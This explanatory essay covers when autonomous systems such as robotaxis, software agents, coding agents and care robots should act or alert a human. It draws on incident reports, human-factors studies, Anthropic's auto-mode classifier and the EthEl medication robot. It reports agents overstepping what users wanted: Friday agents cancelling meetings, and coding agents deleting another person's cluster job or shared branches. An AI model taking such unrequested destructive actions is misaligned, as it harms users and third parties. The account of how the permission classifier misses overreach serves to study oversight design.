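# When an autonomous system should act and when it should alert a human: decision rules for morally loaded situations

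## What an autonomous system can do when a situation has moral weight

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include robotaxis, care robots, some air defence weapons and newer kinds of software assistant. Most of their actions raise no moral concerns, but they occasionally face an *ethically loaded situation*, in which the available actions may harm or wrong someone, or break a rule that protects people. How the system responds depends on its *decision rule*, a stated condition that determines when it acts, stops, asks a human or reports to one. People write these rules in advance, without knowing the specific cases in which they will be used.

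A small incident in Los Angeles illustrates much of the difficulty. In 2025 an interior designer, Ditto Kasendar, fell asleep during a six-minute ride home from a party in a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. After the ride, a Waymo worker tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, got no response and called 911. Firefighters opened the door and asked if he was OK nearly an hour after the ride had ended, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reports in *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*. Suppose the car had stopped in a traffic lane and blocked a bus.

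### Four moves and three recipients

The car in the lane can do four things. It can act, by driving on to the next free kerb or to a hospital. It can stop, which here means staying where it is. It can *ask*, meaning it puts a question to a human and waits for the answer before going on. Or it can *report*, meaning it tells a human or an authority what has happened without waiting for instructions. *Escalation* covers both asking and reporting.

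A system can combine these moves, and it always combines asking with another, because it must do something while it waits for an answer. Its *default action* is what it does while it waits and what it does if no answer ever comes. For example, a car that stops in a traffic lane to ask a human for help remains in the lane while it waits. A rule like "when in doubt, ask a human" is therefore incomplete without a default action and a time limit.

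A rule to alert a human must also specify which human. The closest is the user. Kasendar could have settled everything with one word if he had been awake. The next closest is the company that operates the system, whose staff can look through the cabin cameras and talk to a passenger but cannot shake one awake. Public authorities, such as the police, an ambulance service or a road authority, can open the door, treat the patient and direct traffic. Some of them have legal powers that no company has, but they also have other people waiting for help. A single alert may reach more than one recipient. For example, Waymo tells riders on its help pages that the 911 button in its app also sends an urgent notification to the company's support staff, who may then call into the car.

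Automated driving has its own terms for these ideas. The *automated driving system*, or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. When it cannot or should not continue, it brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state. *Remote assistance* is information or advice from a human elsewhere who does not drive the vehicle. If someone is in the driver's seat, the vehicle can issue a *transition demand*, a request that this person take over.

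### Stopping has victims too

The term "minimal risk condition" is slightly misleading, since it suggests that a stopped car is out of everybody's way. Engineers have decent reasons to favour stopping. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and inexpensive. Processes such as an aircraft in flight are harder, because someone or something must stabilise them instead. Stopping a car seems easier, since it has brakes and seldom hurts anyone by itself when stationary, but the risk depends on where it stops and who is behind it.

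In early March 2026, a stopped driverless car got in the way of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (Axios, 2026) cites the city's emergency medical service as saying that the car briefly interfered with access for one ambulance, that a police officer quickly moved it, and that patient care did not suffer significantly. A follow-up, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026), reports that the ambulance looked for another route, and quotes a Consumer Reports analyst who called the blockage "an unacceptable operational failure". The harm was probably small, but partly because an officer was there to move the car, which no decision rule in the car had arranged.

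Other stops have caused problems for people outside the car. After a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, people had to move more than 60 stalled Waymos off the streets, and some of the cars had blocked first responders. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who sat behind two Waymos at an intersection for 50 minutes before she called the police. Stopping can also harm the passenger. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who stood in front of a robotaxi in San Francisco and demanded the passenger's phone number. The car avoided injuring the men by staying still, but this kept the woman there with them.

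None of this means that it is safe to keep driving. In *Driver passed out as self-driving car kept moving*, Price describes a car in Vacaville, California, that carried its unconscious driver through busy streets until a member of the public called 911 and stayed on the line so that officers could find it. Police later arrested the driver, who had been drinking. They said the car's assistive features need a sober, alert driver, so it was not a robotaxi. Still, the car kept driving by default, and a bystander raised the alarm.

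### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

A system can be unsure of the facts, such as whether the bus ahead is signalling or whether the passenger is breathing. These questions have right answers, which a human with a better view may be able to supply. Someone can check afterwards whether the human was right.

An autonomous system can also be unsure what ought to happen even when the facts are plain. For example, when a patient refuses a medicine, everyone in the room may agree on what she said, what the drug does and what will happen if she goes without it, and still disagree about whether anyone may override her refusal. A better camera can't settle that question, but a human with the authority to decide it can. A passer-by with good eyesight can tell the system whether a bus is signalling, but however wise he is, he has no standing to authorize overriding the patient's refusal.

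An autonomous system may need to send questions of fact and questions of value to different people. Questions of fact should go to whoever can best observe the situation, and questions of value to whoever has the authority to decide. A company's support desk may have neither the view nor the authority. An answer to a factual question can be checked against what was really the case, but an answer about values has to be judged by whether the person who gave it was entitled to decide, knew what was at stake and had time to think.

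Real cases mix questions of fact and value. Whether Kasendar's chest was moving is a question of fact, but how likely a heart attack must be before a crew leaves the station is a question of values, which observing Kasendar can't answer. Austin's dispatchers have answered it in advance by treating a call as a possible heart attack if the remote assistant can't tell whether a passenger is breathing. Many rules work this way. Someone with authority decides the question of values beforehand, so that only a factual question remains when a case arises. Such rules are weakest in cases that nobody anticipated.

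### Why ask, and why not

The most obvious reason to ask a human is that they may know something the system doesn't. A nurse, for example, may remember that the patient was sick after yesterday's dose. The human may also have the authority to approve an action that the system isn't allowed to decide on alone. Asking also means that a person can answer for the decision if it turns out badly.

That last reason is the easiest to abuse. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated vehicles, told reporters covering the sleeping-passenger story that a company loses many of its incentives to fix a problem "when someone else is there to take on the responsibility". Each call to the fire service shifts some of the cost of a robotaxi's blind spot to a city. Responsibility can also fall on a person who had little control. *Drivers of partially automated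 vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* found that people blame human supervisors for collisions the supervisors had no reasonable chance of preventing.

The first argument against asking a human is that it takes time. Kasendar slept for most of an hour without coming to harm, but a man whose heart had stopped would have died in that time. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

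The human may also see less than the system does. Axios reports that, according to Waymo, half of its remote workers are in Arizona or Michigan and half are in two cities in the Philippines. Everything they know about a cabin in Los Angeles comes over a data link. Humans can also be overloaded by *false alarms*, which are escalations where nothing needed a human's attention. Every false alarm uses up attention that a real emergency may need. A commander in Austin's emergency medical service told the city council that the calls about sleeping passengers were "very resource-heavy".

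### The human who only watches

One way around the delay is to let the system act while a person watches. With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only after a human approves, so our robotaxi waits for a remote worker's approval before it pulls out of the lane. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless a human stops it, so the robotaxi pulls out while the worker watches with a stop button at hand. Designers may present either arrangement as *meaningful human control*, but a button does not guarantee what that standard requires, which is that the system's conduct follow relevant human reasons and be traceable to a human who understands it.

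Bainbridge's paper is famous for arguing that being on the loop is close to impossible, even though it sounds like the easier job. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where automatic control had left operators to monitor the machinery and take over when something went wrong. She argued that skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Yet operators are likely to take over when something is wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than usual. They also need a picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one, but a supervisor who has to act quickly must work from minimal information.

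Bainbridge cited vigilance research according to which even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Even someone who could would have no way to check the computer's decisions in real time if the company installed it because it decides faster and on more factors than a human can. That person can only judge whether the decisions look "acceptable". Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the most spending on training that human.

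Later researchers call the result the *out-of-the-loop problem*, in which a person who is still nominally supervising loses awareness of the situation, and eventually manual skill, and so performs badly when the automation fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with thirty subjects, found that automating the execution of a task improved performance while everything worked but hampered recovery when the automation failed. It is less clear how much automation is too much. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found only a few systematic studies of whether a medium degree of automation avoids the problem, and their results were somewhat mixed.

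People supervising an automated system can also fail to act on a danger they are looking at. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, 2018) describes test-track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes before the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle, either another car or a bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, despite instructions about the system's limits and their own duty to supervise. Victor interprets this as a failure to understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

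*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, is a related problem. For *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka gave 80 students simulated flying tasks with 100 events to respond to. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives.

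Overall, however, the aided students did better, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without the aid. Both results matter for decision rules, because the aid raised the average but made people worse at the events the human backup was there to handle. These were students at a simulator, not pilots, but experience seems to protect people only partly. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product did not exist, and the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, so these figures should not be applied directly to a working hospital.

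Human vetoes can work much better than this. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. The doctors examined a mannequin patient and chose drug doses before seeing the AI's recommendation, then said whether they would stop a machine from administering the recommended dose automatically. This put them on the loop, but with a patient in the room, an opinion already formed and no time pressure. The researchers had made a third of the recommendations unsafe by setting the doses extremely high or low. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If only one in twenty recommendations were unsafe and the doctors behaved the same way, about seven in eight vetoes would block safe advice.

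## Software assistants that must choose between asking their user and acting

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave its members personal software agents, each called Friday. The full system, Electric Elves, rescheduled meetings when someone was running late, found speakers for research talks, ordered lunch and posted people's whereabouts on a web page. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes how the agents decided when to hand a decision to their user. The researchers got this wrong at first, but the stakes were mostly other people's time.

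### A rule learned from examples

Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew this better than Friday did, since Friday had to infer it from clues such as a GPS reading. But the user might be driving or away from the screen while colleagues waited in the meeting room. Friday could announce that the user was or wasn't coming, postpone or cancel the meeting, or ask.

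The first version of Friday learned its decision rule from its user. For each decision, it recorded a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of tests. One tree chose the action, and the other chose whether Friday should take it alone or ask. Once Friday had asked, it waited indefinitely, so when the user didn't answer, colleagues were left waiting in the meeting room. The researchers then changed Friday to act alone if it got no answer within five minutes.

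Round-the-clock use led to what Scerri and colleagues call "dramatic failures". Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. It also volunteered Tambe for a talk he did not want to give. Pynadath's agent cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, correctly applying a rule it had learned.

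The cancelled weekly meeting shows the problem with relying on a time limit alone. Friday had asked its user because it was poor at deciding that kind of case, and it was no better at it after five minutes without a reply. A system that decides alone by default when its user doesn't answer will do so in the cases it is least fit to decide. Postponing the meeting would also have been less harmful than cancelling it, since a postponed meeting can still take place.

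### Ask, wait, postpone, then act

The researchers replaced the learned rule with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence that sets out who gets to decide, for how long, and what the agent does to gain time. For example, Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer comes, give the user that extra time, and only then decide for itself. The old rule is also a strategy, but a very short one in which the agent asks, waits five minutes, and then acts.

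Four quantities determine which sequence is best:

- how good a decision each party is likely to make
- how likely the human is to have answered by any given moment
- how much the waiting costs everyone else
- what a postponement costs and how much time it buys

The second of these varied widely. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box at their workstation, an hour to answer a message on a handheld device, and about two days to say whether they wanted to give a talk. If an answer is equally likely to come in any minute, as the researchers assumed in their model, a five-minute limit catches about 63% of the answers from people at their desks and about 8% of those from people with a handheld.

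Scerri and colleagues also derive that an agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the amount by which the human's decision would be better than its own. If that harm builds up at a steady rate and the chance of an answer in the next minute never changes, the agent's position is the same every minute, so an agent that was right to ask should go on waiting. The researchers assumed that the harm from keeping a room full of colleagues waiting grows at an accelerating rate, so Friday should usually take the decision back eventually. Postponing helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because a user who is very unlikely to reply will probably stay silent through the extra time too, and one who replies quickly doesn't need it.

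To pick a sequence, the researchers used a *Markov decision process*, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. The designer lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and a reward or penalty for each step. An algorithm then finds the action for every situation that gives the best expected total over all the steps that may follow. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present situation, not on how the agent got there. A single meeting had 2,800 possible situations, each combining factors such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. The result is like a large table in which Friday looks up what to do next.

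This approach solves the problem of the fifty postponements. The old rule evaluated each five-minute delay separately, and each was reasonable by itself. A planner that looks ahead can calculate that one long delay is better than many short ones. The researchers also made the penalty for a fourth postponement infinite. Users could add their own prohibitions. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and others forbade them to act without asking in certain situations.

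In the model, for a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once had an expected value of 14.8, asking and then waiting forever had a value of −277, and asking first and then acting if no answer came had a value of 41.9. For a large meeting at which the user was a passive participant and away from the department, asking first had a value of 14.6, the same as acting at once. Asking added no value there because the user was unlikely to reply in time and mattered less to the meeting.

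The researchers also varied the penalty for moving a meeting, and found that Friday asked most often when the penalty was moderate. Friday can decide on its own when the penalty is low, because mistakes do little harm, and it can safely leave the meeting alone when the penalty is high. A simple rule to ask more as the stakes rise would therefore make Friday ask unnecessarily when the penalty is high.

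Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and agents usually made at least half of the delays without asking. None of the four earlier mistakes recurred. In the errors that remained, Friday typically asked a few minutes sooner than it needed to.

This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Several of the users had built the system, there was no comparison group, and the researchers themselves judged whether the decisions were reasonable. Users also adapted to their agents. Some began to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

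Friday did not need the full planner to decide when to stop collecting offers from possible speakers, a decision in which the drawbacks of each option hardly changed from week to week. The researchers found that three lines of code, which asked and then acted, closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the full planner.

### What a question costs and what it gains

A simple rule captures much of this. Let $L$ be the loss from a wrong decision, $e_s$ the probability that the system decides wrongly, $e_h$ the probability that the human does, and $c$ the cost of the interruption and delay. If the system acts alone, the expected loss is $e_s L$. If it asks, the expected loss is $e_h L + c$. Asking is better when the first amount is larger than the second, which means when

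$$(e_s - e_h)\,L > c.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant is about to delete a folder it has classified as a duplicate, and a mistake would destroy work worth 1,000. The assistant is wrong in 5% of such cases and its user in 2%. Interrupting the user with a question counts as a loss of 20. Asking lowers the chance of a mistake by 3 percentage points, which prevents an average loss of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. This is more than 20, so the assistant should ask.

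Now suppose the user answers only half of these questions, and the assistant deletes the folder when no answer comes. The expected saving falls to 15, less than the loss of 20 from each question, so the assistant should not ask. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile only if the user answers more than two thirds of the time. But the rule compares only asking and acting. If the loss from leaving the folder alone is only 5, in disk space, the assistant should leave it alone without asking.

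The decision must use the error rates for the case at hand, not an overall average. An assistant that is right about 95% of folders may do no better than chance on one with an ambiguous name, such as "final_new_2", so it should ask the user about that folder.

The idea is older than software assistants. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition machine, such as one that reads printed characters, should reject an item instead of classifying it. Under Chow's *reject rule*, the machine estimates how likely its best guess is to be right, and rejects the item if that probability falls below a threshold set by the penalties for an error and for a rejection. If a correct answer carries no penalty, the machine should reject the item when $e_s L > c$. This is the rule above with $e_h$ set to zero, so the penalty for a rejection is fixed no matter who deals with the item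 afterwards. The planner in Electric Elves made the same assumption, treating any answer from a user as correct.

Research on *learning to defer* drops that assumption. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a system on data that included the human's past decisions. The system can then learn to pass on the cases where that human does better, which are not always the cases that are hard for the system. If a case is equally hard for both, asking gains nothing. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a training method that, with enough data, approaches the best possible division of labour. Under that division, if delay does no harm, the system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right about the case. Both methods need a record of the human's past decisions, and they work only as long as the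 human keeps deciding in the same way.

### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the system's error rate, which the system may not have. Suppose the assistant in the example is wrong 5% of the time but puts its error rate at 3%. It then calculates that asking would save only 10, so it acts without asking. Because the system asks only when it has doubts, the rule gives no protection against confident mistakes. Tambe's agent made a mistake of this kind when it cancelled the meeting with the director, and newer agents make similar ones. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else.

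There may also be no agreed way to measure the loss. Deleting a folder loses roughly the hours needed to redo the work, but the harm is much harder to measure when an assistant reads someone's private messages, a silent passenger dies because nobody called an ambulance, or an agent wrongly reports someone to the police. Designers often respond by forbidding an action outright. The users who kept Friday away from their lunch hour did this, and Claude Code has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside address, that its automatic check should never approve. A prohibition avoids the need to measure the loss, but it also applies in the rare case where breaking it would be right.

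Finally, $e_h$ may rise with the number of questions. A user who gets a hundred questions a day may read each one less carefully than a user who gets one. Each question would then make the answers to later questions slightly worse. If $e_h$ in the example rises from 2% to 4%, asking saves 10 instead of 30. If it rises above 5%, asking makes the outcome worse even if the question is free. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that human attention is a limited resource, and that the safest policy does not ask about everything.

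### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Coding agents are a good test of this last point because they ask their users for permission so often. A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Some of those commands can wipe files, publish passwords or change a database that customers depend on. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code by default asked its user for permission before it ran a command or modified a file.

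Claude Code users approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic first put the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Neither figure proves that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless, and if three in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic's comparison with another kind of question is stronger evidence, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for the work ahead.

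To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

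In terms of the cost rule, the testers had an $e_h$ of about 0.86 on dangerous commands, and the automatic check had an $e_s$ of about 0.11. Asking the human instead of relying on the check would therefore be worse even if asking took no time or effort. Using the testers as an extra safeguard would have added almost nothing, since they refused only six commands that the check had let through.

There are good reasons not to take the 13.6% at face value. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than someone at their own computer. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. The company also had a product to promote, and announced in the same post that the automatic check would become the default. Still,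 the initial 17% is more worrying than the later fall to 5%. Most testers missed the danger before they had much time to tire, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. They may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts, or they may not have understood the command.

Permission prompts can give users too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent proceed without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had not given the user enough information. For example, an agent might ask for permission to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run, so even a well-rested user could not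 judge the request from the prompt alone.

Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. An earlier Anthropic study of agent autonomy, as summarized on the website jc-aiwiki, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic puts the median turn at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

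This looks like a move from approving each action to supervising the system as it works. It could reflect growing trust, fatigue or convenience. Anthropic's study, which The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reposts, notes that manual approval is the default, so part of the change may be people adjusting the product to preferences they already had. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that treated each click on "allow" as evidence of what its user wants would draw the wrong conclusions, much as Friday did.

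*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from a slower kind of review, the review of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, and it covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left fewer comments on the code, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last.

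Reviewers may have sensibly approved more of the agents' work because the agents got better. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out, because they had no direct measure of code quality. They show that the proposed changes did not get smaller, and that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their commenting most, which fits declining care somewhat better than justified trust. Still, even in the later period these reviewers approved little more than a third of what they saw, far below 97%, which suggests that people keep using their judgement when the question includes something they can evaluate.

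### Asking only before actions that are hard to undo

If asking too many questions makes the answers worse, one remedy is to ask only about actions that are dangerous or irreversible. Claude Code's *auto mode*, the default for new sessions on several of its plans since August 2026, roughly follows this approach. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. Everything else, including commands and anything that reaches outside the project, goes to a *classifier*, a language model used only to allow or block actions.

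The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. It may also ask the user directly. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. If it is running unattended, it shuts the process down, whereas Friday's default was to guess.

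In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so small a sample the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (the pull request), for example, probably hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that for someone who checks every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

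The classifier did better in later figures from real use. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task, and a language model graded the harm.

An independent experiment had less encouraging results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required eleven of these, while the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. For others, a model let eight harmless actions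 through and referred the other ten to them. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passes doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | about 40% |

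People who saw fewer prompts did not answer them better. Those who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants who had to decide about everything approved 40%. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it, so the prompts went to more permissive people. Selection can't explain the result in the table, which also counts the actions that "never" blocked.

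The experiment's eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so its results do not contradict the decline that Anthropic found after 50 prompts. The experiment also counts every approval of an unrequested action as a failure of protection, though some probably weren't. All 31 people in the own-rules group who got a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call. Perhaps they wanted the flight confirmed, and they were entitled to extend the task because the assistant and the trip were theirs.

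Making more actions reversible also lowers the stakes. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs each command once inside a *container*, a sealed-off environment that can be restored to an earlier state. The system records what the command did, then either keeps the result or restores the container and tells the agent why. It judges each command by its effects because the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. In tests that paired dangerous tasks with harmless ones using the same command, the system blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Under the cost rule, a restorable container reduces $L$, so fewer questions are worth asking. Restoring the container can't undo sending an email or leaking a password, so a human's answer still matters most for those actions.

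An automatic check also moves power from the user to whoever writes it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only two options, frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users have little or no control over. Claude Code users can edit the lists of what its classifier trusts, blocks and exempts, but not the instructions for judging whether they have consented.

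It is unclear how well people answer the few questions that still reach them. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were answering routine prompts, and a rare question that arrives after three blocked actions might get more attention. An assistant could also ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding agent Devin among the systems that do this. Claude Code's users reject many plans, so they evidently read them, but they may reject them for reasons of taste, and a plan can leave out the detail that matters. One of the incidents on which Anthropic based its checks began with a request to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a project. The agent set out to delete the copies on the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. The user would probably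 have approved a plan with the same wording.

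## A care robot whose patient refuses medication

A robot in a care home brings a patient his ten o'clock medication, and he says "not now". The robot can accept the refusal, remind him later, or notify someone. The user of a software assistant usually wants the task done, but this patient may not want the medication at all, and a competent adult is generally entitled to refuse it. Telling a doctor may protect his health, but it also involves someone else in his decision without his agreement.

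Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, built a decision rule for this situation. In *Machine Ethics* (2007), they describe EthEl, a prototype program that decides when to remind a patient and when a refusal is serious enough to report to an overseer, most likely a doctor. They later put a version of the rule into Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. In *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010), they report that Nao could bring the medicine, walk up and talk to the patient, and e-mail the overseer. As far as they knew, Nao was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

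### Duties with scores

The Andersons start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a *prima facie duty*, which binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. People should keep their promises, for example, but may break a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, which doesn't help a programmer. The Andersons add in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that intuition doesn't help people much either, because their intuitions differ and they tend to favour the duty that suits their own interests.

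For medical decisions, they took three duties from a well-known theory of biomedical ethics. *Nonmaleficence* is the duty not to harm the patient, which here includes preventing harm when possible. *Beneficence* is the duty to promote the patient's welfare. *Respect for autonomy* is the duty not to interfere with choices the patient makes freely and with enough understanding. Each possible action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a severe violation to +2 for strong satisfaction, with 0 if the duty isn't involved.

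Their first dilemma involved a doctor instead of a robot. A patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would probably prevent complications, though these would not be severe, and the patient understands this. The doctor can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

| Action | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
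| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

According to the Andersons, medical ethicists would say that the doctor should accept the refusal. Adding up the rows would instead favour trying again, by 1 to 0, so a rule that reproduces the ethicists' answer can't just add them up.

### A rule learned from four cases

These scores allow 18 versions of the dilemma. The Andersons gave a learning program the right answers to four of them and had it find a rule. They took these answers from a 1989 discussion by Buchanan and Brock, and assumed that bioethicists agree with it.

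The program compares two actions by subtracting one's score from the other's on each duty. It starts with the most permissive rule possible, under which every action is preferable to every other. It then receives the four cases as examples of right answers and the same four reversed as examples of wrong ones. It raises the minimum differences the rule requires until the rule accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. This technique, called *inductive logic programming*, is useful here because the resulting rule can be put into words.

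Under the rule, a health-care worker should challenge a refusal that "isn't fully autonomous" if accepting it would involve "any violation of nonmaleficence" or "a severe violation of beneficence". The rule also gave the right answer in the other 14 cases. The Andersons believe that nobody had stated it before, although the ethicists' judgements implied it. In *MedEthEx*, Anderson and colleagues used the method in a program that advises health-care workers, who can ignore the advice. EthEl instead acts on the rule itself, replacing "try again" with "notify the overseer".

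### From the doctor's rule to the robot's

EthEl also needs a clock, because a missed dose may do no harm at noon and a lot by evening. The overseer enters five things for each medicine:

- when the patient should take it
- the most harm that could come from missing it (for example none, some or considerable)
- how many hours it would take for that harm to occur
- the most good that could come from taking it
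- how many hours it would take for that good to be lost

From these, the program calculates how quickly the scores for reminding and notifying rise and those for doing nothing fall. It reminds the patient once the rule favours reminding over not reminding. If the patient ignores the reminder, the program applies the same comparison to notifying.

The principle changed when the Andersons applied it to Nao. In the *Scientific American* version, the robot should challenge the patient's decision "whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm" or would "severely violate the duty of promoting patient welfare". This version drops the condition that the refusal isn't fully autonomous, and the Andersons now assume that the patient is a competent adult. A doctor following the original rule would accept the refusal of the patient with the religious objection, but Nao would e-mail the doctor about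 it once harm was possible. E-mailing is milder than pressing the patient again, since the doctor can read the e-mail and leave him alone.

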